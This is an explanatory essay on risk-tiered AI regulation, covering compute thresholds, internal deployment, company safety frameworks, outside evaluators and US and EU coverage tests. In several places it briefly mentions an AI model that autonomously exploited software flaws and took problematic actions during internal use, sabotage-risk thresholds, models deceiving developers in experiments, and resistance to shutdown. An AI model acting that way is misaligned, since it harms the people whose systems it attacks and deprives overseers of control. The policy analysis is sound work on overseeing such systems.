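# Risk-tiered regulation of AI research and deployment: whom the rules reach, and when to make them

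## What are risk tiers, and what is the effective scope of a rule?

Risk-tiered regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sets stricter rules for systems and activities that could do more harm. The developer of a program that plays board games has few duties or none, while the developer of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon must test it, secure it, report to a regulator, and may be barred from releasing it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 works roughly this way. In 2025 California and New York passed laws aimed at developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

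Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define risk tiers as categories of expected harm, each with a response decided in advance. Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might count as acceptable and a 5% chance as unacceptable. Committing to a response in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself out of that response when a profitable model lands in a high tier. The cut-offs are political choices about how much risk a society will bear, and Caputo and colleagues point out that AI companies are making those choices where no regulator has stepped in.

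Whether a tier helps depends on which developers and models the rule reaches in practice, and whether it still reaches them as AI gets cheaper and better. This also affects when to write the rule, because the best time may be before anyone can describe the danger well.

### From research to release

Large general-purpose models all go through roughly the same stages. Researchers first try out ideas on small models. The next stage is pre-training, a very large computation in which the model learns from text and other data by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The developer may then let its own staff use the model, which is called internal deployment, and may later offer it to customers or the public.

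Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with strong hacking skills, records when the model went through these stages. Early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release and gave a few partners access for defensive security work. By the date on the card, 7 April, staff had been using the model for six weeks. The card also describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions, so the internal stage carried some risk too.

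A rule could apply at any of these points, but it usually doesn't apply at the research stage. The EU Act, for example, exempts research, testing and development that comes before a system goes on the market or into service. The start of pre-training is more practical. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), regulation of a model begins with the large pre-training run, whose size the company must estimate beforehand. If the estimate exceeds the Act's threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be well before training ends. Caputo and colleagues would go further by having developers assign a tier before pre-training, based on forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and then reassess it repeatedly until after deployment.

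Internal deployment is where the rules get patchy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that built it, and they separate it from development by asking whether the system is already doing useful work. They compared four sets of rules on this point:

- The EU Act covers systems put into service for a developer's "own use". Kwon and Casper think this reaches most internal deployments, though nobody has tested the boundaries.
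- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Both also call for a review of risk assessments before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither defines the word.
- A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit non-compliant deployment, but its sponsors defined deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The prohibition could never bite on a model that stays in the building.

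Part of the trouble is that internal deployment may have no clear start date. A company can gradually go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, without anyone making a decision that a lawyer could identify as deployment. Internal deployment is also becoming more important. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Patel (2026) reports in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested restricting this use through a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one.

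Regulatory duties have traditionally begun when a model is released. Under the EU Act, most duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places the model on the market, which includes offering it for download or through an online interface. In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report before giving third parties access to a new frontier model.

### Counting training compute

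A developer needs something it can count to know in advance whether a model falls under a rule. Several laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because compute is a total, slower chips can reach the same figure by running for longer.

For many large language models a simple approximation works, and the Commission gives it in its guidelines:

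C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

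For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could check this figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the fraction of that speed achieved. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would need about four weeks.

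The example, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". But the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so an acceptable estimate could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

Which compute counts toward the total is also a matter of convention. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including data it discards. It leaves out failed experiments, safety testing, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Because of that last exclusion, two models of similar ability can have very different official totals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only the pre-training run, because the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training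 and because developers fine-tune a model too often to re-measure its compute each time. They concede that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute.

Lawmakers still have good reasons to favor training compute as a measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts and at little cost, and outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a compute threshold also mostly exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler think compute is mainly suited to being a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, and they argue against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

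### What, who, where and when

A compute threshold determines only part of a rule's scope. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) divides scope into four dimensions: what a rule regulates (material), whom it regulates (personal), where it applies (territorial) and when it applies (temporal). For example, the EU's duties for general-purpose models cover models of a certain generality and fall mainly on the "provider" who places such a model on the market. They apply to models on the EU market wherever the provider is based. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

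Most of Schuett's paper is about what a rule covers. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that don't need regulating given the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. A definition can be both. For example, a law covering machines that achieve goals in the world would include harmless game-playing programs. It would also miss a self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goals, even though that failure makes it dangerous.

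Schuett concludes that lawmakers should start from the risk they want to reduce and define a rule's scope by how a system is made, what people use it for, or what it can do, rather than by the term "AI". Schuett answers the objection that courts cope with vague words all the time by arguing that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving the definition to judges only passes the problem to them.

The argument against "AI" as a legal term seems right, but the alternative also has weaknesses. In Schuett's assessment, definitions by use avoid over-inclusion, but none of the three kinds of definition avoids under-inclusion. Schuett therefore suggests combining them, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that were trained on labelled examples. Each added condition makes the rule more precise but also excludes more systems, such as a police system built with a different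 technique. Definitions by use help less with very general systems, which have no particular use. For these, Schuett would look to capabilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself.

### Written scope and effective scope

All of this concerns written scope, meaning the developers, models and activities that the text of a rule covers. Effective scope means the developers, models and activities that the rule reaches in practice. The phrase is descriptive, not an established legal doctrine.

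A rule's effective scope can differ from its written scope as soon as the rule takes effect. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in the oversight of internal models. A regulator needs to know a model's compute, capabilities and uses to establish that a rule covers it, but often has no power to demand those facts until it has established coverage. New York's registration requirement for large developers solves part of this problem by identifying the developers to the regulator, but it doesn't reveal which models they run internally.

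They can also diverge while the text stays the same. For example, a rule might require safety testing for every model above 10^25 FLOP because models of that size can give real help with a biological weapon. Over the next two years, better training methods might cut the compute needed for that ability to a fifth of its original level. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
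| Compute needed for the dangerous ability | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Models with the ability | 8 | 30 |
| Of these, models above the 10^25 line | 8 | 15 |
| Share of dangerous models covered | 100% | 50% |

The rule covered every dangerous model in the first year and covers half of them in the third, although nobody has amended or broken it. A regulator that looked only at its own register could easily miss the change, because the number of dangerous models on it has almost doubled.

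Meanwhile, the same rule may be covering more models that pose no such danger. Heim and Koessler note that as computation gets cheaper, more developers with modest resources can cross a fixed threshold. Some of them will be training models for narrow tasks. The Commission already makes an exception for such a case at a lower threshold. It treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but not if the model only transcribes speech. So a fixed threshold can become more under-inclusive and more over-inclusive at once, and moving it reduces one problem but worsens the other.

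Measures that track risk more closely than compute are harder to use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk, and compute as a proxy for those capabilities. But testing capabilities takes expertise, and the most direct tests can't be run until the model exists, which is too late for a rule meant to apply before training. Estimating the harm itself is harder still, because it depends on who gets hold of the model and how well others can defend themselves.

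Risk tiers therefore need a threshold, based on a proxy for risk that developers and regulators can measure early. The proxies that are easiest to measure are the least directly related to the risk, and that relationship changes over time while the threshold in the statute stays fixed.

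## How can controls be matched to the level of risk?

To build a tier system, a regulator has to name the harms it wants to prevent, estimate them, draw boundaries between tiers and attach controls to each. It also has to decide who assigns an AI system to a tier, and what to do when the right tier is unclear. An invented example shows how these choices interact.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator is worried that AI models will help criminals shut down hospital networks. Caputo and colleagues, whose June 2025 memo came out of an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would start by tracing the path from the model to the harm. The model finds a software flaw, a criminal group gets around the developer's safeguards, the attack works, and the hospital can't treat patients. Each step is something to estimate and a place to intervene. The developer can test the first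 step, but governments are better placed to judge what criminal groups can do.

Analysts estimate that the model creates a 0.2% chance each year of an attack causing $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is 0.002 × $2 billion = $4 million a year. The regulator has already set three tiers:

| Tier | Expected harm per year | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under $20 million | Incident reports |
| Middle | $20 million to $200 million | Safeguards against misuse, outside audit |
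| High | Over $200 million | No release until the risk falls |

The model starts in the low tier. Six months after release, someone publishes software that lets it carry out long attacks unaided, and the analysts raise the chance to 3%. Expected harm is now 0.03 × $2 billion = $60 million, so the model moves up to the middle tier although its developer hasn't changed it. A new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or a newly skilled criminal group could have the same effect. Caputo and colleagues want reassessment to continue after release because of changes like these. To avoid retesting every old model, they suggest testing one representative of each group of similar models, though they say researchers would first have to check that similar models respond alike.

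The developer then adds a filter that stops 80% of attempted attacks, which cuts the chance to 0.6% and the expected harm to $12 million. By this estimate, the model is back in the low tier. But the estimate may be wrong, so Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer, a margin that keeps borderline systems out of a tier that is too lenient for them. They would make the buffer wider where measurement is poor and in the higher tiers. With a threefold buffer, $12 million counts as $36 million and the model stays in its current tier. The filter would have to stop about 89% of attempted attacks for the model to return to the low tier.

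In the example, the developer chose its own fix. Caputo and colleagues call this approach a risk budget, and it lets a company pick the cheapest measures that reduce the risk enough. Alternatively, the regulator can mandate particular controls whatever they cost. That may work better when little is known about how effective the controls are, or when the regulator doesn't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. Caputo and colleagues give protecting a model's parameters from theft as an example of a control that might be worth mandating regardless of cost.

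Multiplying probability by severity also loses some information. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $60 billion disaster comes to $60 million a year as well, but many people would want stricter rules for it. In nuclear power and aviation, risk managers plot likelihood against severity on a grid, which allows a separate cut-off for catastrophes. Other harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, are hard to quantify. For these, Caputo and colleagues recommend basing tiers on scenarios. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. If that doesn't work either, they would base the tiers on what the model can do.

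AI companies mostly do the risk classification now. They have the expertise, but they lose money when a model is put in a high tier. The experts at the Oxford meeting agreed that the current mix of companies, auditors and governments is probably not the best one, but they did not settle on a replacement.

### Sorting by traits

A regulator can sort AI systems by a few traits, which is simpler than estimating the harm each system might do. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assigns systems to tiers by how many of three traits they have to a high degree: autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (doing many kinds of task) and intelligence (matching human experts at what the system does best). Each tier has separate duties for training and deployment.

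| Tier | Trigger | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of an assessment that puts a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
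| 4 | Compute above a fixed cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The training duties are owed to the country with jurisdiction over the laboratory, and the deployment duties to every country where people can use the system. A country with no AI industry could therefore still refuse a model. Tier 4 stays closed until governments agree internationally to lift the cap.

The institute places AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, in Tier 1 because the program is expert but neither general nor autonomous. It places OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, in Tier 2 because the model is both general and expert.

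Counting traits is quick, but it can miss what makes a system dangerous. A narrow model that designed viruses at expert level would be strong only in intelligence, so a company could train it without telling anyone. Counting traits also doesn't eliminate the need to estimate harm, because a Tier 2 developer must still do that before deploying.

At the other end, Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited software flaws without human help, would probably be strong in all three traits. Its developer would then need a proof that the model is controllable, including that it will never resist being turned off. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes but hopes AI systems will soon write software that comes with such proofs. Until they do, Tier 3 looks like a ban on deploying the most capable AI agents.

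### Sorting by use

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but nobody has to calculate it for each system. Legislators made that judgement in advance for whole categories of use:

- The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and inferring workers' emotions on the job.
- High-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and assess whether the system complies before they sell it.
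- Some systems carry duties of disclosure. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, for example, and deepfakes need labels.
- Most other systems, such as spam filters, have no duties of this kind.

The same language model can therefore be part of a high-risk system when a company uses it to rank job applicants, but not when a company uses it to suggest recipes. The provider initially classifies the system. It can argue that a system for a listed purpose poses no significant risk, perhaps because the system only does a narrow clerical task, but it must document its reasoning and can't use this exception for a system that profiles people.

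Tiers based on use don't help much with a model that people can use for almost anything, so the Act has a separate set of tiers for general-purpose models. All providers of these models must meet some documentation and copyright requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The provider of a model above the Act's compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in this class, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

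### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have mostly based their tiers on capability thresholds, meaning triggers set at something a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy whose current version (3.4) took effect on 8 July, has four:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon with potentially catastrophic effects.
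- The model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The test is whether a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.
- An organisation relies on AI systems so heavily, and gives them so much access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.
- AI can automate research in fields where sudden progress would threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

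Anthropic would consider the last threshold met if either its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one year. If compute and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace.

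For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, including filters on dangerous requests and measures against theft, to more kinds of request. The industry recommendation is much more demanding. Under it, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

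GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite retreated from that commitment by making delay depend largely on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all rivals with such models have strong protections that it has yet to match. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

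Anthropic also stopped specifying fixed lists of controls for future capability levels because it had found them too rigid. Instead, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This approach is more adaptable, but it loses much of the benefit of committing to a response in advance.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open up entirely new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, lists the controls that each High rating triggers. A High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cyber capability triggers the same controls, and probably also safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI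 uses a model widely within the company. A High rating in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical capability.

### When nobody can rule a capability out

That gap began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI defines cyber capability as Critical if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had this capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after OpenAI reached that conclusion, announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal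 work with Astra that didn't meet the new standard.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave some idea of the burden. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation it covered. The threshold doesn't account for all of these measures, because part of the response was to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also seems to have worked out much of the response as it went, and it promised to revise its framework.

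Anthropic faced a similar problem, but the evidence was less visible. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model crossed the relevant weapons threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that it later became harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than the company would like. So when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6, which it had judged to be below the threshold.

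This seems a sensible way to handle doubt about which tier applies. The company carries out a higher-tier duty without first having to win an argument about classification. The duty will sometimes fall on companies that don't belong in the higher tier, which is easier to accept when they have to file a report than when they have to halt training.

Between 5 and 10 November 2026, METR and Anthropic gave three different assessments of whether the same early-warning threshold for automated research had been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed on 5 November that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had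 not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, in a filing for investors, the company declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both of Anthropic's statements can be true because the first concerns one model, while the second rests on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The policy allows this because Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Forecasts give earlier warning, but outsiders will find them harder to check than test results. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

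### Outside testing and the power to block

In these cases the company that built the model also classified it and chose the response. Anthropic proposed changing this in June 2026 because it believed that publishing safety practices was no longer enough. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), written mainly for the US government, recommends that large developers test their most capable models in four risk areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

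Within six months of the law passing, each developer would also have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the most capable models, and publish its own view of whether the company's risk assessment was right. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic concedes that the supply of such evaluators isn't mature yet, and would eventually like government to be able to do the job itself.

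On blocking, Anthropic sets out options instead of a single design. An agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

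The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to limit this power. The law could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track for imminent dangers. It could also require the agency to base its case on the four listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk.

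In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the proposal, Amodei compares this arrangement to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. The comparison is a bit generous, because an aircraft needs a certificate before it carries passengers, while the framework doesn't require an evaluator to approve each model before release. The fourth situation concerns models "as deployed", so a developer in good standing could release a dangerous model and face consequences only afterwards.

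Even so, the proposal goes further than OpenAI's of the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the main difference as the power to block a deployment, which the evaluator in OpenAI's version lacks. Amodei (2026) has since called, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for legislation that also puts evaluators inside the companies and limits how fast AI may improve itself.

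### Are the estimates good enough?

Critics can fairly object that nobody can estimate expected harm well enough to sort systems by it. In the hospital example, if the true chance of an attack could be ten times higher or lower than 3%, the expected harm could be anywhere from $6 million to $600 million, which spans all three tiers. Errors of that size are plausible. Tests of a model's capabilities show only the least it can do, because someone may later find a way to get more out of it. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars for some risks are unacceptably large.

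Specifying controls in advance may be no easier. Amodei writes that with a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. He bases this on Anthropic's experience with its own policy. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, as Anthropic has done repeatedly, but amending a statute is much harder.

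Sorting AI systems into risk tiers requires only enough precision to tell which side of a boundary a system is on. An estimate that a recipe assistant's expected harm is between $600 and $60,000 a year is extremely vague, but it still places the assistant clearly in the low tier. For harder cases, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that developers use rough risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on capabilities. Anyone who releases a model without a risk estimate is still accepting some level of risk without stating it.

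This reply is fairly convincing for cybersecurity. Caputo and colleagues expect minor AI-assisted attacks to come before major ones, and organisations already report many attacks, so analysts can correct their estimates as incidents occur. The reply is much weaker for loss of control and automated research, where minor incidents reveal little about how bad the worst case would be. A buffer wide enough to cover that uncertainty could push every frontier model into the top tier.

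When evaluators have examined a model properly and still can't classify its risk, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the Future of Life Institute's plan, the developer can't deploy the model without demonstrating that it is safe. Under Anthropic's, the model would stay on the market because the agency needs a finding of significant risk to remove it.

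## What should decide which developers and models a rule covers?

Most frontier AI laws base coverage on training compute, and some also consider the company's revenue. A lawmaker could instead base it on what a model can do, what people will use it for, or how many users it has. These criteria differ in how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how much checking costs, and how well they track danger.

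| Test | When a developer can know | Cost of checking | How well it tracks danger | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Low | Roughly | Small models with a large model's abilities |
| Measured capability | During training at the earliest | High | Best of the five | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
| Revenue or research spending | Before training | Low | Loosely | Dangerous models from small companies |
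| Intended use | Before sale | Low | Well for everyday harms | Misuse, and models with no particular use |
| Number of users | After release | Low | Well for harms that grow with the audience | Models that few people can use |

Training compute is only one of the things that make a model capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did better the longer it reasoned, and the computation it uses while answering doesn't count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and maths. They think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill with a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

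Compute is also getting harder to count. Post-training used to take about 1% of a model's training compute, and by 2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how a law should count the compute of a model that keeps learning after release, and whether it should cover a small model whose design came from a larger, covered model doing research. Two states could reasonably answer these questions differently, and the same model would then legally be a frontier model in only one of them.

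Testing capability comes closest to measuring the danger. But a developer has to run the tests to find out whether the law applies, so even a startup with a harmless model would have to pay for them. Developers would also have a reason not to test thoroughly. Experts still disagree about some dangerous properties, such as whether models that deceive their developers in experiments would do so in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a main purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to gather the evidence that would settle such disagreements, so coverage can't depend on settling them first.

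Some definitions compare a model with its rivals instead of naming a fixed ability. According to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, the Trump administration's unpublished voluntary framework of August 2026 concerns models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. If regulators keep updating the comparison, the definition stays narrow, but a model that can help build a biological weapon is no longer covered once enough better models exist.

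Covering models by intended use works well for hiring software but badly for catastrophic misuse, because nobody who wants a weapon will declare it. Covering them by number of users suits harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice from a popular chatbot. User numbers play a minor role in the EU Act. The Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether to add it to the systemic-risk class, and presumes a high impact on the market once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A test based on user numbers would have missed Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic withheld it from general release.

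### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favor entity-based rules, which cover a developer because of its size or spending rather than the properties of one model. They suggest using a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, to decide which developers are covered. They would still allow some requirements for individual models, within a broader set of rules about how the company works.

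US law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly. An AI company above the threshold would know that the rule covered it before planning a training run, and couldn't avoid the rule by making a model slightly smaller or using a technique that the law doesn't count. The rule could also address risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as theft of secret research methods or an employee sabotaging safety systems. And it could cover internal models without anyone having to decide when internal deployment began.

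The argument for an entity-based rule depends on frontier AI being expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. As long as costs stay that high, a spending test will cover nearly all of these companies. But it will miss a small team that can build a comparably dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying methods that a large laboratory paid to discover. A compute threshold has the same weakness, because it also treats money as a sign of danger.

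A spending test can also catch companies that pose no such risk. A bank or a carmaker could spend $1 billion a year on AI without building anything close to a frontier model. Lawmakers can fix this by covering only companies that also exceed a training compute threshold, though that brings back some of the problems with counting compute. Spending has its own ambiguities, such as how to treat chips that a company uses both for research and to serve customers. These probably matter less than the ambiguities in compute, because the largest developers spend far more than any likely threshold and couldn't get below it with clever bookkeeping.

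Revenue seems a weaker measure than spending for deciding which companies a rule covers. A well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it has sold anything, but its spending shows up early and is closer to the activity that creates the risk.

### The thresholds in law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which takes no position on any particular bill. It describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before they choose a threshold. Disclosure, outside assessment and the reporting of harms after release are different goals, so one law may need several thresholds. For example, the number of users could sensibly determine who must report harms, but not who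 must test for weapons capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues also want lawmakers to be able to change both what a threshold measures and the level at which it is set.

The table gives the thresholds in four laws and in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan federal bill. It also includes two proposals: Anthropic's June 2026 framework and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

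| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10^25 FLOP: presumed systemic risk | No test |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties: over $500 million annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California |
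| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: *large* means over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; *very large* means over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Anthropic framework | Proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| ARI blueprint | Proposal | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million on training in the past year |

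The EU threshold creates only a presumption, and it applies to companies of any size. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the three states use nearly identical definitions, although Illinois also requires outside audits. New York's law originally also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. This made compliance simpler for developers, but it removed a way to cover small models that inherit a large model's abilities.

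Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees. It comes closest to choosing a test for each duty. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out what each group would have to do:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
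- A large developer must also register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a safety framework, and have an independent auditor check each year that it does so.
- A very large developer must also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill treats them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. In exchange, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

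The bill would require a startup that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only the heavier duties are limited to a handful of companies and exclude startups, although a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, described the whole bill that way in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office.

The bill also leaves out developers that spend heavily but have little revenue. A company counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion in three years and sold nothing would not need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's proposal would cover that laboratory because a company has to pass only one of its two size tests. The FRONTIER Act also lets the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though it tells the regulator to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency. Those gains are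 a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability.

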